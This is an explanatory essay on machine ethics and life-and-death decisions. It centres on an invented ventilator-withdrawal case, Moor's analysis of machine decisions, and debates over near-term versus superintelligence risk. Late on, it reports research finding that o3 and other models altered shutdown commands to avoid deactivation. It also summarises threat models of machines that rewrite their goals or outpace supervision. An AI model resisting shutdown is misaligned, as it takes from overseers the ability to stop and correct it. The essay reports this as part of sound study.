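# Machine ethics and life-and-death decisions by existing machines

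## What it means for a machine to make a life-and-death decision

Machine ethics is the study of how machines should behave morally and whether they can be built to do so. Part of the field deals with life-and-death decisions, which are choices that foreseeably determine whether a particular person lives or dies. Doctors in intensive care make such decisions when they stop a treatment that keeps a patient alive. Drivers and soldiers sometimes make them in seconds. Software already supplies some of the information that people use in these decisions, and engineers could use existing methods to give it a more direct influence on the outcome.

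Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how closely machines should be involved in life-and-death decisions. Some would let machines decide wherever they do better than people. Others would keep these decisions with people however accurate machines become, or would let machines advise while a person makes the final decision. They also disagree about whether a machine should have ethical principles. All of these positions depend on what it means for a machine to make a life-and-death decision, which can refer to very different arrangements.

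### Four degrees of delegation

In an invented case, a woman has been unconscious on a ventilator for nine days. Software that reads her chart estimates her risk of dying in hospital at 95%. If the figure is sound, about five of every hundred patients like her will leave the hospital alive. The hospital could connect this software to her treatment in four ways.

1. The software shows the number. It sits on a screen beside her blood pressure and laboratory results, and the doctors make of it what they will.
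2. The software recommends withdrawal of life support, which means stopping the ventilator or any other treatment that keeps her alive. A doctor still has to give the order.
3. The software acts unless a clinician objects. It announces that it will stop the ventilator at six o'clock, and until then a doctor can cancel.
4. The software acts alone. It stops the ventilator, and nobody has the chance to cancel.

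The first two arrangements are decision support, in which software informs or recommends and a person decides. The last two are closed-loop systems, which make and carry out decisions without a person's approval, although in the third a person can still veto them.

The largest change in this series is between the second and third arrangements. Suppose the doctor on duty is busy with another emergency and does nothing. The woman stays on the ventilator under the first two arrangements but dies under the third. A hospital could truthfully say that a doctor has the final word in both the second and the third, even though the doctor's inaction leads to her death only in the third.

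### Selecting an action and weighing the options

In *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, the philosopher James Moor (1979) distinguished two senses of "decide" to answer the objection that software only computes and never really decides. In the narrow sense, to decide is just to select a course of action. Someone who picks a card during a card trick decides in this sense, and so, arguably, does a tossed coin. In the broad sense, deciding also includes investigating what could be done and weighing the alternatives before selecting one.

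Moor thought computers could decide in the broad sense too. His example was Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which looked a few moves ahead and scored each resulting position with a polynomial whose terms represented configurations of the board. By playing many games, some against itself, it adjusted the weights of those terms until it beat a human champion. The program found the available moves, evaluated them and chose one based on the evaluation, and Moor saw no reason not to call this a decision. He also did not think consciousness was essential, since people make complicated driving decisions in heavy traffic while thinking about something else.

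The distinction matters for the woman on the ventilator because the software in the fourth arrangement might be very simple. If its programmers have written "stop the ventilator when the risk of death reaches 95%", it decides only in the narrow sense that it selects the action. It assesses only her chance of dying and weighs nothing against it. A machine can therefore make the final decision about a person's life without doing most of what a doctor does to reach one.

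Another objection is that people make the decisions and only use computers to make them. In Moor's view, this confuses the ability to decide with the power to decide. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power, which comes from an election under the Constitution. Voters use the president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. People can likewise give a computer the authority to decide, which is more than giving it the task of calculating. To do that, Moor wrote, "is to delegate control".

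A program's power to decide need not match its ability. An excellent prognostic program may have no power, as in the first arrangement, while a crude one may have complete power. A study showing that software predicts death better than doctors do is therefore evidence of the software's ability, but it doesn't settle whether anyone should give it the power to decide. Moor wanted to answer that question separately for each situation, based on results.

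### When a ranking settles the outcome

A machine can also gain power without anyone deciding to grant it. Moor imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when it had only worked out which 20% of the employees had the least seniority. He objected that the announcement exaggerated what the computer did, and he was right, because the managers chose both the layoff and the seniority test. But once they had made those choices, the computer's list determined who lost their jobs.

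The same can happen with ventilators. Suppose that in an epidemic ten patients need a ventilator and the hospital has nine. Its policy is to treat the patients with the best estimated chance of survival. The software only ranks the ten patients and makes no recommendation. The ninth patient's estimated chance is 41% and the tenth's is 40%, so the tenth goes without, though a slightly different laboratory value might have swapped them. The people who wrote the policy never heard of either patient, and the doctor who follows it has not compared them. Formally, this is the first arrangement, in which software only displays numbers, but for the tenth patient it works like the fourth.

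A machine's ranking amounts to a decision whenever the people using it act on it by fixed rule or habit. The conditions for this have existed in intensive care for years. *From Asimov’s laws to real world challenges* describes tools from Apache Medical Systems that give physicians and hospital administrators real-time, risk-adjusted information for managing high-risk patients. It also reports a worry from 1992 that people with such help may give up their own responsibility and rely on the machine's advice. To find out how much a hospital has delegated, one would want to know how often its doctors depart from the software's output and what happens to them when they do, because reading the manual is not enough.

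### The parts of a decision to withdraw life support

The 95% discussed so far is only one part of the decision, and a real case shows the others. In 2017 an English hospital trust was caring for Mr Y, a man with a prolonged disorder of consciousness who was kept alive by clinically assisted nutrition and hydration. According to the UK Supreme Court's judgment, his wife and children believed that he would not wish to be kept alive given the doctors' view of his prognosis. The clinical team and the family agreed that stopping the feeding would be in his best interests, and that he would then die within two to three weeks. The trust asked the High Court to declare that it did not have to seek a judge's approval in such a case, where everyone agreed.

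That history involves four separate questions: what will happen to the patient, what he would have wanted, whether further treatment benefits him, and who has the authority to stop it.

The prognosis is a prediction, and a number is a reasonable way to express it. But a doctor or a family needs to know more than the risk of death. Two patients with the same 95% risk may have quite different lives if they survive.

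The patient's wishes are a different kind of fact. The American Medical Association (AMA), in *Withholding or Withdrawing Life-Sustaining Treatment* (2022), holds that a patient with decision-making capacity may have any intervention stopped, even if death will follow and whether or not the illness is terminal. If the patient is unconscious, a surrogate exercises that right on their behalf. Patients can leave instructions in an advance directive, but according to the AMA's summary of its code, these never override what a patient with capacity wants now. For the woman in the invented case, someone has to find out what she wrote or said and work out how it applies to a situation she may never have imagined.

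Deciding whether treatment is a benefit requires a value judgement. The AMA's *Code of Medical Ethics Chapter 2* lists considerations that include the pain and suffering caused by the intervention, the degree of and potential for benefit, the impairments that may result, and the patient's quality of life as the patient experiences it. The list has no rule for weighing these against each other. One person would accept weeks of discomfort for a 5% chance of going home and another would refuse, so the same prognosis can support opposite decisions.

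Finally, authority can be disputed even when the rest is clear. The same chapter directs physicians to an ethics committee or a similar body if there is no surrogate, if people cannot resolve a disagreement about treatment, or if the surrogate's decision is clearly not what the patient would have chosen or mainly serves the surrogate's own interests. To apply that last provision, a physician has to notice that a surrogate is acting out of self-interest, which medical tests don't show.

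Software might do well at one of these parts and badly at another. A hospital that withdraws treatment because a score is accurate has answered the question about prognosis but left the other three open, or has answered them without noticing, since a 95% threshold already includes a judgement about how small a chance is worth pursuing. These decisions affect many patients. According to the American Academy of Pediatrics (2017), many deaths in intensive care units for children and newborns follow an agreed decision by the medical team and the family to withhold or withdraw treatment.

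### Withdrawing treatment and killing

Medicine and law both distinguish stopping a ventilator from killing the patient. The AMA (2013) defined life-sustaining treatment as treatment that prolongs life "without reversing the underlying medical condition". When the treatment stops, the condition takes its course, whereas a lethal injection would kill even a healthy person. The AMA accordingly deals with withdrawal and euthanasia in separate opinions in its *Opinions on Caring for Patients at the End of Life*. It also sees no ethical difference between withdrawing a treatment and never starting it, though it acknowledges that the two may feel different to the people involved.

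English law reaches a similar conclusion by focusing on whether giving treatment is justified. *An NHS Trust and others (Respondents) v Y*, a summary of Mr Y's case by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, starts with the House of Lords decision in *Bland* (1993), which held that doctors do not commit murder when they withdraw treatment that no longer serves the patient's best interests. *Aintree* (2013) went further and made it unlawful to continue such treatment. When the UK Supreme Court decided Mr Y's case in 2018, it said that the fundamental question for a patient who cannot decide is whether giving the treatment is lawful, which it is only if the treatment is in the patient's best interests. The court agreed with the trust on the need for a judge, though the law reporters at ICLR (2018) note that it also advised doctors not to hesitate to involve the courts, above all when a decision is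 finely balanced.

Switching off a ventilator is the same physical act in a lawful withdrawal of treatment and in a homicide. The difference is whether someone has properly established the patient's wishes, her interests and who has the authority to decide. A closed-loop system that stopped the ventilator based on the 95% alone would do so without any of this having been established. English law also protects a doctor who treats in the reasonable belief that the treatment is in the patient's best interests, but it is unclear what would count as that belief if no doctor had formed one.

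### Machine ethics and four kinds of ethical agent

The field that studies such machines is fairly young. The science writer Mitchell Waldrop introduced the term "machine ethics" in 1987 in *A Question of Responsibility*, an *AI Magazine* article that begins with Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics. Sustained research came later. In 2004 the computer scientist Michael Anderson, the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and their colleague Chris Armen presented the paper "Towards Machine Ethics" at a workshop. The following year the AI society AAAI held a symposium on the subject. Its organisers argued that only human beings had engaged in ethical reasoning until then, and that it was time to add an ethical dimension to at least some machines. The papers listed by AAAI (2005) include a design for a mobile robot based on utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one with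 the best overall consequences. Two books then shaped the field, *Moral Machines* by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen in 2009 and a collection edited by the Andersons in 2011.

The introduction to *Machine Ethics* (Anderson and Anderson, 2011) separates the field from the ethics of people who use machines. A person who steers an ordinary vacuum cleaner is responsible for using it properly, but a robotic one moves by itself, so any precautions have to be built into its design. The field has since gained a medical branch. *Machine Medical Ethics* (van Rysewyk and Pontier, 2015) includes chapters on who should have the final say in doctors' ethical decisions, closed-loop devices that stimulate the brain, and robots that would help eligible patients die at their own request.

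Moor's *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006) introduced the field's most familiar classification. His more popular version, *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), describes the four kinds as follows.

- An ethical impact agent has effects that matter morally, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time. So do the robot jockeys that ride racing camels in Qatar, because they reduce the exploitation of children for the job.
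- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Moor's examples are cash machines that must pay out the right amount and aircraft devices that alert pilots who are too near the ground.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information about a situation and work out what to do, including when principles conflict. Asimov's robots are fictional examples.
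- A full ethical agent also has features such as consciousness, intentionality and free will. A normal adult human is the standard case.

Explicit ethical agents come closest to what philosophers now call artificial moral agents, machines designed to take moral considerations into account when choosing what to do. *Artificial Moral Agents* (Misselhorn, 2022) describes a modest example, in which researchers have tried to give a prototype of the Roomba vacuum cleaner an ethics module that takes account of the lives of animals, such as a ladybird in its path.

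Some philosophers think Moor applied the word "agent" too broadly. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the weaker kinds are not agents at all. Misselhorn agrees about the watch and the cash machine, whose moral qualities she traces to their users and designers. She is more willing to speak of agency when designers can no longer foresee what a system will do, as with programs that play Go far better than the people who wrote them. The objection is fair, but it matters less for life-and-death decisions than one might expect, because a device that controls a hospital ventilator can cause a patient's death even if it is not an agent in any interesting sense.

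The kind of machine is a separate question from how much of the decision is delegated to it. Misselhorn explains that Wallach and Allen place machines on two independent scales, autonomy and ethical sensitivity. An autopilot has a good deal of autonomy and little or no ethical sensitivity, while MedEthEx, a program for teaching medical ethics, has the reverse. The ventilator software could fall almost anywhere on these scales. If it only computes a risk, it is an ethical impact agent. If its designers add a lock that prevents anyone from entering a withdrawal order until a surrogate has signed, it becomes an implicit ethical agent. A version that weighed the woman's known wishes against her prospects would be an attempt at an explicit ethical agent. Any of these versions could merely inform the doctors or, in principle, act alone.

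### Which machines count as near-term

A near-term machine is one that is already in use or that engineers can build with existing methods. At least five kinds of technology fit this definition, and they would do different things at the woman's bedside.

The simplest kind of system is a scoring formula, which turns a patient's measurements into a prognostic score, an estimate of the risk of death. A rule-based program applies rules that people have written, each linking conditions to a conclusion. MYCIN, which Moor discusses in his 1979 paper, had over 200 such rules for choosing drugs against bacterial infections. It prompted the physician for laboratory results and facts such as allergies, recommended a treatment, and could show which considerations had led to its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases.

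Nobody writes the rules for a trained classifier. The program adjusts itself to the records of earlier patients until it can sort new ones, for instance into those likely to die and those likely to live. It may be more accurate than a formula, but also harder to question. Unlike the others, a language model, which learns from enormous amounts of text, can read a whole medical record together with the family's account of the patient and write a fluent argument for or against withdrawal. Language models are hard to place in Moor's scheme because they discuss ethical principles with ease, yet nobody can point to the place in the program where a principle is applied. Anderson and Anderson had already reported the view that neural networks that learn to be ethical fall in a grey area between implicit and explicit agents.

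A robot can physically carry out a decision. In a hospital, a ventilator under software control is already a machine that acts on a patient. Keeping the patient comfortable is the harder engineering problem. The AMA requires physicians to follow the standards of good palliative care when they withdraw life-sustaining treatment, so a system that acted alone would also have to ensure that the patient did not suffer while she died.

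The category excludes superintelligence, meaning a machine far more capable than people at almost everything. The crudest form of the fourth arrangement would not require such a machine, because a formula, a threshold and a switch would be enough.

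## Whether the question is urgent now or belongs to superintelligence

A hospital could build a crude machine for stopping ventilators today, but that doesn't mean anyone needs to argue about such machines now, because people never build many of the things they could. Some writers also think that AI will raise serious ethical problems only with superintelligence, and that a machine controlling a train or a ventilator is a side issue. Several founders of machine ethics disagreed and used trains as examples in their argument.

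### Driverless trains

*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) begins with the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley will kill five workers unless the driver steers it onto a branch line, where it will kill one. By 2006 driverless trains were common at airports and were beginning to appear on the metros of London, Paris and Copenhagen. Allen and colleagues argued that as a rail network grows more complex, its computers become more likely to face a case like Foot's. They asked whether a computer should take into account that five railway workers are on one track and a child is on the other, if it has that information.

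They did not think the trains of 2006 could make ethical decisions, and called them "ethically oblivious". But they argued that small steps from existing technology already create a need for machines that can. They declined to predict whether those steps would ever lead to human-like AI, and one attraction of their argument is that it doesn't depend on such a forecast.

Allen and colleagues gave an everyday example. Allen had driven from Texas to California without using his credit card, and when he finally tried to buy fuel with it, the company's computer flagged his account because he was almost 2,000 miles from home. He phoned the company and explained, and an employee removed the flag. Allen and colleagues then asked how people would feel if an automated medical system denied a relative a life-saving operation. The stakes are higher in the medical case, and the patient might die before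 anyone could correct the mistake.

Allen and colleagues concluded that a complex autonomous system must itself be able to recognise harmful consequences and choose its actions accordingly, which goes beyond ordinary product safety. They compared such a system with a toaster that catches fire. Nobody blames the toaster, though its designers may be at fault. An autonomous system might be just as blameless, but people would still need protection from it. Hundreds of engineers in different companies may build its parts, and perhaps none of them can predict how the whole will respond to a new situation.

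### Whitby's replacement question

The technology ethicist Blay Whitby reached a similar conclusion by asking under what circumstances, if any, people would accept a moral judgement from a machine. He proposed this question as a replacement for whether a machine can really make a moral judgement, a debate that tends to get stuck on consciousness and free will. Alan Turing had done something similar in 1950, when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test of whether one could pass for a person in conversation.

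Whitby argued that people would accept such judgements in some circumstances, and that this raises urgent practical problems. Suppose the family of the woman on the ventilator asks a program whether it would be right to stop the ventilator. The program answers yes, the family accepts the answer, and she dies. She would still be dead if a philosopher later proved that the program never made a moral judgement, and somebody would still have to ask who chose the program's values and who is answerable if they were bad. These questions arise as soon as people rely on the machine, which may happen long before it deserves their trust.

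Whitby acknowledged that people rarely choose freely which moral judgements to accept, since authority, social expectations and religion limit the choice. He also thought that computers carry their designers' prejudices and so are more prejudiced than they seem. These limits and the hidden prejudice both make people more likely to accept a computer's moral judgements unwisely.

A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics describes a question similar to Whitby's. A speaker at a workshop on military robots asked the audience whether they would let another person make a moral decision for them, and then whether they would let a machine do it. The post points out that everyone already lets other people make moral decisions for them. A patient who asks her doctor "what would you do?" is partly asking for a moral judgement.

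In *On Computable Morality* (2011), Whitby wrote that people were already using machines to give moral advice and even to make moral decisions. He separated whether this can be done from whether it should be, and asked whether society ought to control or ban the research. Whitby (2015) gave a more specific reason for urgency in medicine, which was that he thought the IT industry, which supplies the machines, had historically shown rather low standards of ethics and social responsibility. If he is right, this is a problem for hospitals regardless of how intelligent the machines become.

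### The argument in premises

The two arguments can be combined as follows.

1. Near-term machines already select actions on which particular people's lives depend, or soon will.
2. Designers cannot foresee every situation in which these machines will act.
3. In some of those situations, the right action depends on values as well as facts.
4. People will sometimes let the machine's choice stand.
5. It takes a long time to work out how a machine should choose, or where to stop it from choosing, and the work is harder once the machine is in use.
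6. So people should start this work now, without waiting for superintelligence.

Trains illustrate the first premise poorly. Allen and colleagues gave no example of a real train that had to choose between victims, and a train that brakes for anything on the line isn't comparing lives. Medicine provides better examples because hospitals already use scoring systems, and a fixed threshold is enough to turn a score into a decision. The premise is plausible if the machine only has to decide in Moor's narrow sense, but much more contestable in his broad sense.

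How far designers can foresee situations depends on the machine. Wallach (2009), in *The Challenge of Moral Machines*, accepted that designers of simple applications can anticipate every situation and program a suitable response. A ventilator cut-off at 95% is simple but still dangerous. Its designers know that patients have wishes but left those wishes out. Poor foresight is therefore only one way for a machine to go wrong, and the argument doesn't need the second premise for every machine. That premise does hold for language models, which people can ask about almost anything.

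The premise about values needs little defence here, because the woman's prognosis doesn't settle what she would have wanted. Whitby argued philosophically for the premise about acceptance and did not measure how often people accept a machine's judgement. But that premise requires very little, since a choice on a busy ward can stand simply because nobody has time to question it.

The fifth premise is the most doubtful, and the history of driverless trains counts against it. London Underground first tested them in April 1964. According to Allen and colleagues, rail workers feared for their jobs and passengers doubted the safety claims. More than forty years later, computers were driving Central Line trains through stations, but a human driver was still in the cab. If every technology spread this slowly, there would be plenty of time to think. The premise is more convincing for software, which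 doesn't need new tracks or tunnels. A hospital that already has a prognostic score could quickly attach a threshold to it.

Even if all the premises are true, they support only the conclusion that the work should begin. Allen and colleagues went further, calling the design of artificial moral agents "necessary and inevitable". That doesn't follow, because the work might show that machines should not make some decisions. They partly conceded this, saying that if such agents had clear limits, engineers should turn to more human intervention. Wallach likewise saw that people could stop extending autonomous systems to ever more activities instead of building moral machines. Critics who think nobody should build moral machines could accept the case for urgency and choose that alternative.

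### Superintelligence and methods for limited machines

One objection is that all this effort goes to the smaller problem, since a badly designed superintelligence might kill everyone and not just the many patients that a badly designed ventilator program might kill.

Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, illustrated the danger with a thought experiment. An unstoppably powerful genie announces that it will return in fifty years, when you must give it a consistent set of moral principles to enforce throughout the universe for ever. If you tell it to maximise pleasure, it might fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasant experience possible. If you tell it to minimise human suffering, it would probably find a way to kill everyone painlessly. If you tell it to satisfy human desires, it might rewire people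 to want nothing except to lie on the ground. Muehlhauser and Helm attributed these results to the genie's immense power and to its literalness, since it follows exact specifications without common sense. They expected a vastly powerful machine to have both properties.

The objection also holds that methods developed for limited machines will fail for powerful ones. Shulman, Jonsson and Tarleton (2009), in *Machine Ethics and Superintelligence*, identified four assumptions behind much of machine ethics:

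- People design the machine, and it cannot alter its own architecture.
- People are more powerful than the machine, so they can give it reasons to cooperate.
- People can test the machine in conditions much like those in which they will use it.
- Development is gradual, with many opportunities for human supervision.

A superintelligence might violate all four. It could rewrite its goals, so its designers would need to give it a goal system that it would not want to change. It might be able to impose its preferences by force. Behaviour that was harmless in early tests could become catastrophic as its knowledge and opportunities grew, and its intelligence might increase too quickly for anyone to supervise. Shulman and colleagues thought that rules linking particular situations to particular actions would be too rigid for such a machine, and that it would need explicit values that fully reflected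 humanity's and the ability to choose actions by their expected outcomes.

Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, gave two reasons why the change to superintelligence might be sudden. First, if the software for general intelligence turned out to be much harder to develop than the hardware, a great deal of cheap computing power would already be available when someone wrote it. Second, the machine might improve itself repeatedly. On this view, research has to begin before anyone can tell that it is needed, so the question is urgent now, but for future superintelligence rather than for existing machines. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2016), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, argued that superintelligence has distinctive features and that long-term policy should give extra weight to the considerations that follow from them.

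*Don't worry about superintelligence*, a response to Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the subject, argues that the danger is too unlikely to matter much. It holds that it is rational to assume people will solve the problem, and that fear of very improbable outcomes should not delay the benefits of AI. This is not a strong reply, because nobody knows the probability, and Shulman and colleagues had already argued that even a low probability would justify preparation, given how large the consequences would be.

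A better reply is that superintelligence is dangerous, but the danger doesn't settle what to do about limited machines. Shulman and colleagues themselves said that the four assumptions reflect the near-term future well. A hospital can test its ventilator software on old records, supervise it and switch it off. It has good reason to use the methods that make this software safe, even if they would be useless against a superintelligence. Research funders may reasonably put superintelligence first, but a hospital choosing a threshold this year cannot wait for the results of that research.

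The genie example partly applies to the hospital, because the threshold is applied just as literally, though it lacks the genie's power. A program told only to minimise suffering would favour stopping treatment for almost any patient in pain, since the dead do not suffer. Muehlhauser and Helm were describing how this mistake could end the world, but it could also occur on a single ward.

### Whether existing machines decide anything

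Another objection is that existing machines make no ethical decisions, so machine ethics is either premature or a misleading description of engineering. Engineers decide when a train should brake, and the train carries out their instructions. The field's supporters provide some evidence for this view. Wallach admitted that machine ethics tended to be "highly speculative" because AI research was still relatively primitive. Meier, Hein and colleagues wrote in *Algorithms for Ethical Decision-Making in the Clinic* (2022) that machine intelligence already helped medical staff with several tasks, but that nobody had handed ethical decisions over to computers. Their program was a proof of concept meant only to give advice.

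People write the rules, as the objection says, but the rules still contain value judgements. An opinion post for the BMJ, which refers to the first death caused by a self-driving car in 2018, argues that vehicles cannot avoid the moral judgements implicit in their programmed rules. An engineer who sets the distance at which a car brakes has accepted some risk to pedestrians in exchange for a smoother journey. The car later applies that judgement to someone the engineer has never met. Whether the car or the engineer "decided" depends partly on how we use the word, but the rule matters just as much to the pedestrian either way.

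Whether engineers or machines make the decisions matters for responsibility. If engineers make them all, ordinary professional ethics may be enough, with no need for a separate study of how machines should behave. Allen and colleagues would answer that engineers can't be the only ones exercising moral judgement when they can't predict what their system will do. This is a good answer for a trained classifier or a language model, but a poor one for a formula with a threshold, because anyone can read the rule and ask who approved it.

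Calling the question premature also confuses the two questions that Whitby separated. People can discuss whether a machine should withdraw life support before anyone has built one that does it well. If they wait, the first hospitals to use such machines will settle the matter by default. The discussion would be wasted only if people were unlikely to build these machines, but the technical barrier is low.

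### Whether one concern crowds out the other

Even if both present and future risks matter, people have limited attention. In 2023 *Nature*'s editors called on people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* quotes this editorial and a *Washington Post* article that dismissed existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, as "purely hypothetical". *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the UK House of Lords considered fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate issues, though the Lords did not rule out catastrophe.

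Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether such distraction occurs. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Participants in three groups read five news headlines with short introductions. One group read about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ between groups in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later studies, they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be.

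The existential headlines made people more worried about existential risk, raising their ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. If the critics were right, the same headlines should have lowered concern about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows how the headlines affected ratings of those harms. The adjusted P-value indicates how easily chance could produce an effect of that size, allowing for the many hypotheses tested. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

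| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact if they occur | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact if they occur | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
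| Likelihood within ten years | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

Only the fall of 0.42 points in the second study supports the critics. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It also did not recur in the third study, which was larger and had each participant rate every statement instead of one from each category. Participants in the third study also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, although they expected the two to have roughly equal impact.

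Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence of distraction. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* treats the distraction claim as false. That is too strong, because the experiments measured what members of the public thought just after reading a few headlines. A legislature has fixed hours and a research funder has a fixed budget, so either could neglect one problem for the other even if the public stayed concerned about both. The experiments also tested only whether talk of existential risk distracts from AI's present harms, not whether arguments about trains and ventilators take attention away from superintelligence.

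There is some evidence that nearer harms hold people's attention better. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that messages about extinction have not produced sustained public mobilisation, and that concern rises when communicators talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. Two of the researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, a campaign group, so they have a professional interest in which messages succeed. If the researchers are right, a story about a hospital ventilator may interest people in AI risk generally more effectively than a story about human extinction.

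### One problem or two

Some researchers refuse to choose between near-term and long-term concerns. Fabrizio Gilardi told the University of Zurich that public discussion should not be "either-or". Bostrom and Yudkowsky's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* covers both near-future problems and the safety of machines approaching human intelligence. Wallach thought engineers should build moral dispositions into the foundations of complex systems rather than add them later, because future robots might want to override the restraints placed on them. If he is right, design habits formed with today's machines could affect how safe later ones are.

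The four assumptions that Shulman and colleagues list support a version of this view, because they need not all fail at once. For example, a machine might behave differently in use than in tests while remaining far less powerful than the people who run it. Near-term problems would then not give way to long-term ones on a single date, and engineers would have to check each assumption for each machine.

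Tests of existing models suggest that this is more than a theoretical possibility. In May 2025 *The Independent* reported that AI safety researchers had found OpenAI's o3 model capable of altering shutdown commands to avoid deactivation. Models from Anthropic and Google behaved similarly, though o3 was the most prone to it. The researchers suspected that training had inadvertently rewarded the models for getting past obstacles instead of strictly following instructions, but the cause remained unclear. The finding matters for supervision, which depends on being able to switch a machine off, but it has little bearing on whether a machine could judge when to stop a patient's treatment.

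The question about existing machines also remains partly separate from the one about superintelligence. The ventilator program with a 95% threshold satisfies all four assumptions. It can't rewrite itself, it has no power over its owners, and hospital staff can test and supervise it as much as they like, but it could still stop the treatment of a woman who would have wanted to continue.

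## The case for letting machines decide where they do better

If tests showed that a program made better decisions about ventilators than the doctors on the ward, some people would want the hospital to let the program decide. They think keeping the doctors in charge would harm patients for the sake of appearances. Moor's 1979 paper is an early and careful defence of this position. Supporters can now also point to machines that make urgent decisions with good results.

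### Competence as a question of fact

Moor first asked whether computers can decide well. Mathematics sets some limits. For example, no program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop running. But this limit seems to apply to people too, and Moor expected computers to do better than people on this problem. He cared about how well a computer does a particular task compared with a person.

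Moor claimed that a computer's ability at an intellectual task is essentially a matter of fact, that people can gather evidence about it, and that for most tasks nobody yet knew whether computers would ever match people. Enthusiasts and sceptics both rejected the last claim. The AI pioneers Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that machines would handle the full range of human problems "in the visible future", while the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought further significant progress extremely unlikely. Moor thought neither side had the evidence. Software has improved enormously since then, but that doesn't weaken his argument that people should test the machine they have.

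A program's results on one task may be a poor guide to how it will do on another. Moor's example was DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory data. On certain families of molecules it was an expert even by the standards of the best chemists, but in most of chemistry it was a novice or worse. A hospital should therefore be wary of a program that has done well only on different patients or a different question.

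What counts as evidence depends on the kind of decision. Some decisions, such as bets on a horse race, have clear standards, meaning people can classify each one as correct or incorrect. If a gambler regularly picks winners, it hardly matters that he can't explain how. Other decisions have fuzzy standards. Nobody can count how many "correct" grades a professor has given, so a critic has to look at the professor's reasons for individual grades. Moor thought a computer could pass this test too, and cited MYCIN, the program that recommended antibiotics and could explain its recommendations.

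Both kinds of standard apply to the woman on the ventilator. Predicting whether she will die in hospital is like predicting the horse race, because the outcome will show whether the prediction was right, at least while treatment continues. But no later event will show whether the doctors were right to stop the ventilator, so that decision is more like the professor's grades.

Moor held that a good enough record justifies trusting a computer even if it does not reason as people do, and that a computer that outperforms people probably works differently from them. This is reasonable when the standards are clear. When they are fuzzy, we have to rely mostly on the computer's justifications, which are less reliable now than they were in 1979. MYCIN's explanations listed the rules that had produced its advice. A language model can write an impressive justification for withdrawing treatment whether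 or not the reasons it gives influenced its answer.

Moor ended with two questions that people must keep asking about any computer that makes decisions:

1. What is the computer competent to do, and how has anyone demonstrated it?
2. Given our basic goals and values, why is it better to use a computer in this situation than a person?

He worried that economic incentives would discourage people from asking. Medical researchers have since adopted part of the first question as a standard for prediction rules. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* calls it vital to compare a rule's accuracy with that of clinicians' estimates, and notes that some researchers want this done before anyone studies how the rule affects care. The second question is harder to turn into a statistical test, and developers can easily skip it.

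### Three maxims with counterexamples

Moor considered three simple rules about what computers may decide. He called them "dubious maxims" and found a counterexample to each.

Moor thought that if a computer made certain medical decisions far better than doctors, saving many lives and preventing much suffering, there would be a powerful moral argument for letting it decide, even if the doctors wanted to keep the job. This argument counts against the rule that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. The rule still has some merit, because people enjoy the freedom of running their own lives. A computer that competently decided which shoe you should put on first would only make your life worse.

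Another maxim is that computers should never make decisions that people can make more competently. Moor's counterexamples are factory work and long space voyages, which may be so boring or dangerous that it's worth accepting somewhat worse decisions to spare people from them. This argument gives little support for letting computers decide about life support, and Moor himself wrote that we do not want a less competent computer to make life-or-death medical decisions. Deciding to stop a ventilator is distressing, and a hospital might like to spare its staff from it, but any harm from a worse decision would fall on the patient.

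The last maxim is that computers should never make decisions that people cannot override. Moor thought this the most reasonable of the three but objected to it with a hypothetical case. Human drivers kill tens of thousands of people and injure hundreds of thousands. Computers drive much more safely, but the accident rate soars whenever people override them. He argued that in that case we should not let people override the computers.

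Some general evidence suggests that adding a person can make decisions worse. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. According to MIT Sloan, where the research took place, it covered 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, the combinations did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, with losses in tasks that involved making decisions. Combinations tended to beat both partners when people outperformed the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

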